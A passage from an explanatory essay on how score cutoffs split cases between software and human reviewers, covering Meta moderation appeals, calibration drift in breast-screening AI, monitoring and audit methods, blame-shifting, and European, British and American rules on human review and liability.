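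An appeal can give the reviewer information that the classifier lacked. Meta now lets people say why they think a removal was wrong, as the Oversight Board advised. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals over hate speech removals, and 80% of the users who appealed gave a reason. Of those who did, a fifth said they had meant to raise awareness and a third said they had been joking.

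An appeal does not always reach a person, however. In the Al-Shifa case, software removed the video and then rejected the user's appeal because, according to the Oversight Board, Meta's classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. A classifier's score adds little as a check on a removal that was also based on a classifier's score. The Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* covers three posts about the war that users had asked Meta to remove, and in each case an automated tool also led Meta to close their appeals without human review.

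Meta says that people make the final decision when someone appeals against a disabled account. Many of the more than 750 comments that the Board received in its first case about a disabled account tell a different story. According to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, many users believed that no person had been involved even in their appeals. They could not see who had decided, and people with complaints are more likely to write in, so the comments do not disprove Meta's statement. But an outsider can't confirm it either. The Board wants platforms to tell users what part automation played and to give priority to human review of borderline cases on appeal. (EU law also restricts fully automated handling of complaints.)

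That case also shows that getting a post reviewed can depend on whom the victim knows. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* explains that Meta escalated the matter after she complained to employees she knew. Meta first removed a different post about her, and it identified the threats and disabled the account only after a second review. Since January 2025, Meta has also relied on users' reports to find less severe violations, so users now trigger many reviews of posts left up as well as posts taken down.

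Even a successful appeal may correct only one post. A Meta reviewer mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of images that software removes automatically. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case.

Changing the deferral rule helps people who never appeal. After software removed a Brazilian post about the symptoms of breast cancer, the Board advised Meta to improve its detection of text in images. Over 30 days in 2023, the improvements helped send reviewers 2,500 more posts that software would previously have removed. Meta widened the band of deferred cases for one kind of harmless post without loosening its cutoff for nudity in general.

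### Reporting rules and secrecy

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report what they use automated moderation for, how accurate it is, its possible error rate and what safeguards they apply. The largest platforms must report twice a year and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. A platform that removes a post must also tell the user whether it used automation. Meta's reports under the act also include counts such as government requests by country and removals that followed user reports.

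An error rate for each language is more useful than one worldwide average, which can hide poor results in Polish behind good ones in English. But the breakdown leaves out Arabic, which is not an official EU language. The error rates also don't reveal the cutoffs, because a good classifier with a low cutoff can have the same error rate as a poor one with a high cutoff. If platforms calculate their error rates from successful appeals, Platform B will look as accurate as Platform A.

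Platforms argue that publishing the cutoffs would help people evade them. A spammer who knew that removal starts at 0.90 could rewrite a message until it scored 0.89, but only if the spammer could see the scores. Otherwise the spammer has to post different versions and watch which ones stay up, which doesn't require knowing the cutoff. People already get around filters by writing "unalive" for death or misspelling "covid", as the Oversight Board notes. Zuckerberg's public announcement that filters would stop looking for less severe violations was probably more useful to evaders than the cutoff would have been.

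The argument for secrecy is stronger for details such as which words raise a score or which regions temporarily have looser cutoffs. It is also stronger when spammers can easily test thousands of messages, because knowing the cutoff might save them some of that testing.

Critics reply that secrecy hides a decision about speech. Kayyali points out that a platform can call a classifier "99% accurate" without saying which measure it means, and argues that the mistakes affect some communities more than others. The cutoffs leaked in 2023 support this concern. Meta had publicly promised to apply its rules equally around the world but was using a different cutoff for Palestinians, and users found out only because someone gave internal documents to a newspaper.

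A platform could disclose the tradeoff without disclosing the scores. For each policy area and language, it could publish the share of automatic removals just above the cutoff that turn out to be mistakes. If that share were 20%, the public would know that the platform accepts one wrongful removal for every four correct ones in that range. Spammers would learn almost nothing about how to stay below the cutoff.

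## How cutoffs drift and who corrects them

The band of deferred cases can change even when nobody changes the cutoff, because the scores depend on the machine that took the image, the people who come in and how they behave. When the scores shift, cases cross the cutoff even if the classifier ranks them as well as ever. The guaranteed error rates discussed earlier don't protect against this, because they assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases.

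A downward shift in scores is harder to notice than an upward one. Suppose new equipment lowers the four scores in the 10,000-case example from 0.01, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.95 to 0.005, 0.04, 0.20 and 0.85. With the cutoffs still at 0.05 and 0.90, the system clears 9,000 cases instead of 7,000, and 270 of them are positive instead of 70. Reviewers receive 1,000 cases instead of 2,700, so they have little reason to complain. If the scores rose instead and reviewers received most of the 10,000 cases, somebody would probably report the problem to the vendor that day.

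### A software upgrade in Scotland

Researchers in Aberdeen found an upward shift when they tested Mia, a commercial program by Kheiron Medical Technologies, on mammograms from 55,916 women. Radiologists had already read the mammograms without Mia between 2016 and 2019, so the test affected no patients. Mia scores each exam from 0 to 1, and Kheiron's preset cutoff was 0.1117.

At that cutoff, Mia would have recalled 48.3% of the women in the test set. The first human reader had recalled 5.4%, and the service as a whole about 5%. Mia ranked exams well, since a random exam with cancer scored higher than a random exam without it about 95% of the time. But nobody had evaluated Mia on the model of mammography machine that this service used.

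To recalibrate, the researchers gave Kheiron 16,204 past exams, including 200 with confirmed cancer, and Kheiron returned a cutoff of 0.2938. With that cutoff, the share of women Mia would recall jumped on a different date for each of four machines. The image files showed that each machine's software had changed from version 1.7 to 1.8 on that date. Mia had not changed, but its monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% with the old software and between 24% and 39% with the new. The first human reader's recall rate hardly moved, so a change in the women screened is unlikely to explain the jump.

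Kheiron then supplied one cutoff for each software version, 0.2712 and 0.4319. The upgraded machines had produced so few cancers that the researchers had to send 35 more. The results for 45,444 exams, 303 of them with cancers that screening had found, were:

| | Women recalled | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset cutoff | 48.3% | 298 | 21,631 |
| Mia, one cutoff per software version | 13.0% | 277 | 5,619 |
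| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 | 2,185 |

After recalibration, Mia detected 21 fewer cancers but avoided about 760 false alarms for each one it no longer detected. Even the American radiologists who seemed willing to accept 162 false alarms to detect one more cancer would accept that trade. Compared with the human reader, the recalibrated Mia still raised about 215 more false alarms for each additional cancer it detected. Counting the 47 of 138 interval cancers that Mia flagged would make this comparison more favorable to it.

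The Royal College of Radiologists includes the case in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), its guidance for British hospitals, but describes it as a live deployment in which an upgrade tripled the recall rate to nearly 50%. This account merges two separate problems. The preset cutoff produced the rate of nearly 50%, mostly on machines that had not yet been upgraded, and the tripling appeared only after the first recalibration. A hospital that relied on the guidance might check its cutoff after upgrades but not before first use.

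*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the Aberdeen group's later use of Mia in live screening. Human readers reviewed any exam that Mia flagged but ordinary double reading had passed. The evaluation plan published with the paper required a validation report before the study started, and Kheiron recommended recalibrating. The team lacked the time and governance arrangements to recalibrate, so it reused cutoffs from the older exams. It also paused all changes to the mammography machines during the study.

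Mia flagged 14.6% of 10,889 exams, about 170 more than it would have at the earlier test's rate of 13.0%. De Vries and colleagues suggest that chance or an earlier change to the machines' software may explain the excess. Since people reviewed the flags, the extra ones mainly took up their time. The 1,345 additional reviews led to 55 recalls and found 11 cancers. Pausing equipment upgrades works only for a short study, because a hospital can't postpone them for years.

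### One cutoff for three kinds of machine

A screening program with several kinds of machine can have the same problem without any upgrade. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial program on 22,673 past exams from six Swiss sites. It scores exams from 0 to 100:

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
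| Exams flagged at a shared cutoff of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Screen-detected cancers missed at 23 | 2 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 33 |
| Cutoff chosen for the device | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Exams flagged at that cutoff | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Screen-detected cancers missed at that cutoff | 4 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 33 |

Scores on the Philips device remained about ten points lower on average after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other differences between the women. An executive at the program's maker said the program was trained mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The Philips device is a real example of the downward shift that nobody complains about. At the shared cutoff, its images generated the least work, and the program missed more than a third of the cancers that screening had found among those women.

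Separate cutoffs reduced the number of flagged exams by almost a third overall, but the program still missed 8 of the 33 cancers on the Philips device. Blum and colleagues conclude that a program may have to stop using AI on some devices. Recalibration can undo a shift in scores, but it can't restore information that the classifier fails to extract from an unfamiliar image. The exact cutoffs are also less certain than they look, because the researchers chose them with Youden's index on the same exams they used for testing, which included only 21 cancers of any kind on the GE device.

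### A new threshold for Google's system

Google's breast screening AI also needed a new cutoff within weeks when researchers connected it to two London screening services. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, had set each service's cutoff with exams from around 2016. They then ran the system silently on 9,266 new exams from late 2023 and early 2024, so it did not influence anyone's care. They wanted the AI to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first human reader:

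| | Service 1: AI | Service 1: first reader | Service 2: AI | Service 2: first reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cutoff | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| New cutoff | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The new cutoff met the target exactly at the first service but missed it by more than three points at the second. The AI ranked the new exams as accurately as the old ones. Newer mammography machines are one likely cause of the shift. In the older data, the AI recalled 6.3% of women examined on an older Hologic model and 10.9% of those examined on the newer model that the Scottish service also used. But human readers had also become more selective since 2016, and the mix of patients had changed.

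Kelly and colleagues used the recall rate because they did not yet know which women had cancer, much as the tuberculosis team in Manila had used its referral rate. But if an AI recalls more women because more of them have cancer, raising the cutoff to bring the workload back to normal misses some of those cancers. Comparing the AI with people who read the same exams reduces that risk, because their recall rate should rise too.

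### Early and late signals

An organization can count the cases it clears, defers and flags on the day they arrive. The share of cases that Mia would recall at the Scottish machines rose from roughly one in ten to roughly three in ten, a change visible in about 100 exams. A fall in sensitivity takes far longer to detect, because 100 exams contain less than one cancer on average. Britain screens women every three years, so some interval cancers appear almost three years after the exam. Loan defaults and appeals against removed posts also take time.

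Even the early signals vary from week to week, so somebody has to decide how large a change deserves attention. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* discusses a method from manufacturing, in which statistical limits define the normal range and anything outside them counts as a breach.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, applied such limits to two commercial chest X-ray programs, using past X-rays from two British hospital groups. Suppose a program normally flags 10% of X-rays, and the hospital wants to know if the odds of a flag double, which would raise the share to about 18%. The monitoring software keeps a running total:

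flagged X-ray: add log(2/1.1), or about 0.60

unflagged X-ray: subtract log(1.1), or about 0.10

At the normal rate the total tends to fall, and at 18% it tends to rise. A second total is used to detect a halving of the odds. The researchers adjusted the expected rate for each patient's age and sex, and used 5,000 simulated runs to find a limit that would give a false alarm about 5% of the time.

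Luis and colleagues also checked whether the X-rays looked unusual and whether readers accepted the programs' findings. The programs' outputs were stable for most findings, but readers at one hospital group accepted them more and more often. They suspect automation bias. Disagreement between people and the program is a common warning sign. If people stop questioning the output, disagreement falls, and a hospital could mistake a growing problem for an improvement.

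Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring software, and the test did not measure whether an alarm would have prevented any harm. Two of the three signals have results from only one hospital group, because the software kept raw data for only 30 days and the researchers collected the second group's data too late.

### Auditing the cases that nobody reads

None of these early signals shows how many positives the system has cleared. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out that hospitals normally find such mistakes by comparing radiologists' reports, which they can't do once no radiologist reads the cleared X-rays. (British law does not yet allow an AI to report these X-rays alone.) They propose that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI classifies as normal.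 They don't expect staff's reports of harm to be enough, because staff report few problems with medical devices.

Random audits work better when mistakes are common. Suppose a platform checks 1,000 of its automatic removals. If the error rate rises from 10% to 15%, the expected number of mistakes rises from 100 to 150, well beyond what chance would explain. A breast screening program that checks 1,200 cleared mammograms would expect to find 1.2 cancers at a false omission rate of 0.1% and 2.4 if the rate doubled. The program couldn't tell the two rates apart, even if the auditing radiologists missed nothing.

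The organization can learn more by checking extra cases near the cutoff, but it must then correct for checking them at a higher rate. Suppose the system has cleared 9,000 cases with very low scores and 1,000 with scores near the cutoff. People check 1% of the low-scoring cases and find one positive among 90. They check 20% of the cases near the cutoff and find ten among 200. The raw rate is 11/290, or 3.8%. But each low-scoring positive represents 100 cases and each positive near the cutoff represents five, so the estimated total is 150 positives, or 1.5% of the 10,000. Finding one more or one fewer positive among the 90 low-scoring cases would change that total by 100.

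The correction works only if the organization recorded each case's chance of selection. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) uses it in tests of an audit plan that keeps part of a fixed budget for regular checks and adds more checks for a short time after a surprising result. With 100 checks in total, the system recovered within ten batches of cases after repeated changes about 64% to 80% of the time.

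Late outcomes can make even a careful correction inaccurate. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports experiments in which estimates based only on cases with known outcomes were biased, and audits removed most of the bias. When the delay depended on whether a case was positive, the correction removed 79% of the bias if some outcomes never arrived. But if all outcomes eventually arrived, the uncorrected estimate of sensitivity was almost exactly right, and the correction made it about 5.5 percentage points too high. This is a risk for lenders, because they rarely learn of defaults and full repayments at the same time.

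### The duties of hospitals and vendors

In Britain, manufacturers must by law monitor their devices after sale, and the Royal College of Radiologists recommends that hospitals monitor them too. A hospital should put one person in charge, compare a sample of AI results with biopsies or other outcomes, and track how often staff disagree with the AI. It should also check results separately for each kind of scanner. The hospital sets its own limits for action. For example, if disagreement over collapsed lungs rose from 3% to 8% across two audits, it might review those cases and watch the program more closely.

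The Royal College of Radiologists urges particular care after any update, including updates to the AI. After one update to a program that measures lung nodules, the old and new versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change their follow-up.

Since October 2024, British hospitals have also had to keep a list of the software that helps them interpret X-rays and similar images, with its version number. That list would not have revealed the Scottish problem, because Mia's version stayed the same while the mammography machines' software changed. Hospitals also need to record changes to their imaging equipment, and someone has to tell the people who monitor the AI before each change.

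If the program's performance changes, the hospital is supposed to contact the vendor, which may recalibrate it. Neither can easily do the recalibration alone. The Scottish service had the data on confirmed cancers, but the vendor, Kheiron, supplied the cutoffs. The Aberdeen researchers thought a cutoff that users could adjust might help, but that many centers would lack the data or expertise to set it. They suggested that a national framework could set it instead.

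Many hospitals can't detect drift without the vendor. Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)*, write that most customers have no independent way to measure performance or drift. They present a prototype that does so for software that looks for brain bleeds. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) also concludes that most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring.

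### ATMON and the return to human reading

Vara's certificate to clear mammograms without a radiologist depends partly on a monitoring system called ATMON. It tracks changes in mammography machines, technical faults, daily performance signals, and cancer detection and recall rates. If the signals go outside set limits, ATMON switches the site back to having radiologists read every mammogram.

Vara's system, ATMON, probably sets the cutoffs. In its press release, Vara (2026) wrote that ATMON "sets and monitors each site's operating point", meaning its cutoff. The Next Web and AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* attribute the same description to the company. In a post on the same day, Vara wrote only that ATMON "monitors" the operating point. None of these accounts gives the limits or explains whether a screening program can change them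 or veto a new cutoff.

Vara presents ATMON as the human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require. The Next Web notes that this requirement won't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

Going back to human reading is a sensible response to a sudden change, such as a machine upgrade, because nobody has to know the right new cutoff. A slow loss of sensitivity is less likely to prompt this response. A site that screens 2,000 women a month and finds 6.7 cancers per 1,000 finds about 13 cancers a month. If the system began to clear two of those each month, it would take about a year to distinguish the drop from chance, unless another signal changed first.

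The site also needs enough radiologists to take the work back. If the software clears 60 of every 100 exams and two radiologists read each of the other 40, the site needs 80 readings, compared with 200 for full double reading. A program that had cut its staff to match the smaller workload would face two and a half times the work on the day ATMON triggered a return to full double reading. Several sites could face this at once if they all installed the same machine upgrade.

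## How the band moves responsibility

Suppose a woman has breast cancer and Mirai gives her mammogram a score of 0.06. If the hospital's cutoff is 0.05, a radiologist reads the mammogram, and anyone who later asks about a missed tumor can find the radiologist's name on the report. If the cutoff is 0.08, the system clears the mammogram and nobody reads it. The woman is no worse off than if a radiologist had missed the tumor, but she has to find out who built the software, who chose 0.08 and who agreed to leave her mammogram unread.

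The Mirai counts show how many mistakes change hands this way, if radiologists decide the remaining mammograms as they did before:

| Cutoff | Cancers the system clears | Cancers radiologists read and miss | All missed cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule-out | 0 | 148 | 148 |
| 0.05 | 49 | 129 | 178 |
| 0.08 | 98 | 106 | 204 |

Raising the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.08 reduces the radiologists' misses by 23 but increases total missed cancers by 26. A hospital that tracked only its radiologists' mistakes would think screening had improved.

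Who has to explain a cleared cancer depends on why the score was low. If the software gave an obvious tumor a very low score, the developer has the most to explain. If a scanner upgrade lowered all the scores, the people who should have been watching for drift also have a lot to explain. Often, though, nothing has malfunctioned. A hospital that sets the cutoff at 0.05 can expect the system to clear about 49 cancers in 114,229 exams, and only the people who accepted that number can answer for those cancers.

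Reviewers aren't solely responsible for the cases inside the band either, because somebody else decides how many cases they get, how long they have for each one and whether they see the classifier's score.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the nearest human operator for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator absorbs blame and protects the technology's reputation.

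One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the press initially blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for some of the cooling water, so the operators relied on a misleading reading. The plant's managers had also kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

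Another is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognize her as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was off whenever Uber's software controlled the car. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver, who may have been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

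The closest parallel to a deferral band is in Elish's account of aircraft autopilots. An autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot has by definition worked correctly, so only the pilot can have failed.

Selective risk can have the same effect, because it leaves out every case that the system passes to a person. In the 10,000-case example, with a band from 0.05 to 0.90, the system makes 85 errors on the 7,300 cases it decides, or 1.2%. Reviewers who miss 20% of positives and wrongly flag 5% of negatives make 207 errors on the other 2,700, or 7.7%. With a single cutoff at 0.50, the system would have made 480 errors on those 2,700 cases, so a manager who compared only the two error rates might wrongly conclude that the reviewers were less reliable than the system.

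Elish doesn't claim that every automated system shifts blame this way. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its operators could not tell that anything was wrong. When the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and a newspaper blamed a computer mistake in its headline.

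When the system clears a scan that contains a cancer, the case is more like the Therac-25 accidents than like Three Mile Island, because no radiologist is present and the harm emerges slowly. Rule-out should therefore protect radiologists from some undeserved blame. But Elish studied public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and we can't tell from a few famous accidents how often operators take the blame in ordinary work.

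### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

Legislators may be helping to create moral crumple zones. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasize that people must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

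Green's first objection is that people are bad at recognizing when an algorithm is wrong. Police officers in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do depart from risk scores, but often to detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust the output more even when it is wrong.

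The other objection is that a promise of human oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks that the chief and the vendors bore more responsibility than the detective because they chose to deploy such a system.

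One reply is that oversight fails when reviewers lack what they need to do it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the system and the situation, have self-control, and intend to do the job properly. A moderator with ten seconds per post, or an underwriter whose manager reverses every approval, fails at least one condition.

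This is a definition, so it can't prove that real reviewers will meet the conditions. But lacking a real choice seems to affect how people see their own part in an accident. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone with no meaningful choice about what it did felt that they knew less, and had less to do with its crash, than people who had a choice.

Much of Green's evidence also comes from people who see an algorithm's recommendation and must decide whether to follow it. People have a different task in a deferral band with full hand-over, especially if they can't see the score. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, letting people decide the middle band without seeing scores gave better results than using the model alone. Inside a well-chosen band, people are more accurate than the system, because the edges are set where that becomes true. Green's argument that overseers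 have an almost impossible task, because they must check a system that predicts better than they do, therefore doesn't apply there.

Green acknowledges that staff in one American child welfare agency overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and leaves open how far oversight can improve. So the first objection depends on how an organization sets up its reviews. The objection about false reassurance is harder to answer. Reviewers in the 10,000-case example may do excellent work on their 2,700 cases, but that is no evidence about the 7,300 they never see, and an organization could still advertise the whole system as having "human oversight".

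Green would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before using it. For a deferral band, the evidence would have to include how often reviewers are wrong at different classifier scores and how many errors the system makes outside the band.

### How jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI

A reviewer inside the band may also have to defend a disagreement with the software in court. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes an experiment on how jurors might respond. Michael Bernstein of Brown and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors and read about two radiologists facing lawsuits, one who missed bleeding in a patient's brain and one who missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers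 randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem and whether the participant learned the AI's error rates.

For the brain bleed, the results included:

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
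| The AI missed it too, and participants learned its false omission rate | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but was in a much worse position when participants knew that the AI had caught it than when the hospital had used no AI.

This gives radiologists a reason to agree with the software against their own judgment. Recommending an unnecessary follow-up rarely leads to a lawsuit, whereas dismissing a correct alert might. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and each rejection could leave evidence that the software had flagged a suspicious area. A hospital may set its cutoffs as if a missed cancer were as bad as 30 false alarms, but radiologists who fear a lawsuit may accept many more than 30 to avoid one miss.

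Having the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result can reduce this problem. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up experiment with 282 participants. In the case they judged, the AI had correctly flagged a brain scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a drug that made the damage worse. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result visible, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

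The lower figure is close to the 56% for radiologists without AI in the earlier experiment, so an unaided first reading may remove most of the penalty for disagreeing. The extra reading takes time, and the experiment did not test whether it helps radiologists find more bleeds. But Green cites research in which people made better use of an algorithm if they had to decide for themselves first.

Physicians react this way too, as well as lay jurors. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, presented a case about a chemotherapy dose to 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants knew that the doctor's decision had harmed the patient, and rated how reasonable it was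 from 1 to 7. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, Americans rated following it 5.45 and rejecting it 4.74, while German physicians rated them 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, all three groups rated following and rejecting it similarly.

These are individual opinions about short written cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate. Opinions may also change as people get used to AI, which Bernstein says is happening quickly (Penn State Health News, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 2026). All three experiments put a doctor on trial, so they can't show how jurors would judge a hospital whose software had cleared the scan with no doctor involved.

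### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

European law makes a distinction similar to the band's, between decisions made by a machine alone and those that involve a person. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts "solely" automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious consequences for someone. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result.

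Article 22 applies when the classifier refuses a loan because the score is above the upper cutoff, but not when an underwriter refuses it after really assessing the application. The rule matters less at the lower cutoff, where the classifier approves loans, because few applicants object to an approval.

The line is harder to draw when one company produces the score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

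The CJEU relied on what happened in practice, noting that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern that companies could get around Article 22 if the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* explains that the duties now fall on the credit agency as well as the lender.

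The ruling gives no percentage at which a lender begins to draw "strongly" on a score. In the earlier loan example, underwriters approve 81% of applicants with a 15% default risk, all of whom the software would have refused without a review, so it would be hard to argue that the score determines those outcomes. The score clearly does determine the outcome above the upper cutoff of 19.2%, where the lender refuses everyone. The difficult cases are those in which underwriters review the applications but refuse nearly all applicants with low scores. SCHUFA's customers were separate companies, but the CJEU's worry about evasion seems to apply equally to a lender that scores applicants itself.

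### What an applicant can find out

In a later case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let them understand and challenge the decision. The test, quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, requires the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form.

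A complicated formula would not satisfy that test. It may be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the two sides' interests, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025).

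The ruling does not specifically require companies to publish their cutoffs. But an underwriter would have reviewed the application of someone with a 19.5% default risk if the risk had been 19%, and that is arguably part of the procedure "actually applied". Knowing this would also help the applicant, because correcting one small mistake in the data could be enough to get a human review.

### Other European rules on human review

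The EU's rules on consumer credit now go further than Article 22. Since November 20, 2026, a borrower has been able to ask the lender for an explanation and a human review whenever the credit check involved automated processing. The right applies even if an underwriter took part in the original decision, so a lender can't avoid it by adding a token reviewer.

The AI Act regulates the quality of oversight. It classifies software that judges people's creditworthiness, and AI in many medical devices, as high-risk. Developers must design each high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were postponed and are now due to apply to credit scoring from December 2, 2027 and to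 medical devices from August 2, 2028.

The AI Act doesn't generally require a person to decide each case, so it leaves room for rule-out. A hospital could meet the oversight duty by having someone watch the system and stop it when necessary, which is close to what Vara says its monitoring system does. Ordinary content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Platforms have a separate duty under the Digital Services Act. They may remove a post automatically, but if the user complains, qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, which cannot be fully automated. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Small companies are mostly exempt. The rule creates a deferral band based on complaints instead of scores, so even a post scored 0.99 must get some human attention if its author complains. If the rule had covered the complaint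 over the Al-Shifa video, which software rejected because a classifier was confident, a person would have had to be involved.

### Who pays when the software was wrong

New EU product liability rules, which cover software, including AI, are due to apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. If the evidence is too technical for the injured person to prove the defect, a court can sometimes presume it. In such a claim, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes a patient by blaming a mistake by a third party, such as a radiologist.

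The rules cover physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, so they could help a woman whose cancer the software missed. They will rarely help someone who lost only money because of a refused loan, or whose post a platform removed.

Even the woman with cancer may have no claim, because a miss does not prove a defect. If a vendor accurately states that its software clears 3% of cancers at a given cutoff, one of those missed cancers may be a result that everyone should have expected. The hospital can reply that it followed the vendor's instructions and used an approved cutoff. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when people are harmed but nobody seems responsible. Raising the lower cutoff puts more patients in this position.

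A hospital that chooses its own cutoff may take on some of the manufacturer's liability. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can count as its manufacturer. Choosing a cutoff within the range the vendor allows should not count as a substantial modification, but going far outside that range might. This gives hospitals another reason to get the vendor's agreement in writing before changing a default.

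### British and American law

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. It gives organizations more freedom to make significant decisions automatically, as long as they tell people, let them contest the decision and offer human intervention. Tighter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so the quality of the review now determines which rules apply.

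A British patient who sues over a missed tumor usually has to show that the radiologist did something no responsible body of radiologists would support. The hospital normally pays if the radiologist was an employee. If software cleared the mammogram, the patient may instead have to show that the hospital was careless in buying the software, setting its cutoff or monitoring it. That is probably harder to prove, because the evidence is in committee papers and vendor files rather than one image that another radiologist can look at. Britain's strict product liability law dates from 1987, and it is unclear how far it covers standalone software.

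US federal law gives people no general right to have a human make decisions about them. A patient suing for malpractice must prove that the doctor owed a duty of care and caused the injury by breaching it, and juries usually decide. Lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, whether an underwriter or a program made the decision. Section 230, a federal law, blocks most lawsuits against platforms for leaving up or removing users' posts, so moving the band hardly changes a platform's legal risk.

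California is stricter than the federal government. Its privacy regulator has adopted rules for technology that makes significant decisions without human involvement, and companies already using such technology have until January 1, 2027 to comply. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyze it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Data covered by federal financial and health privacy laws are largely exempt, so many lenders and hospitals will not have to apply this test.

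### Review that exists only on paper

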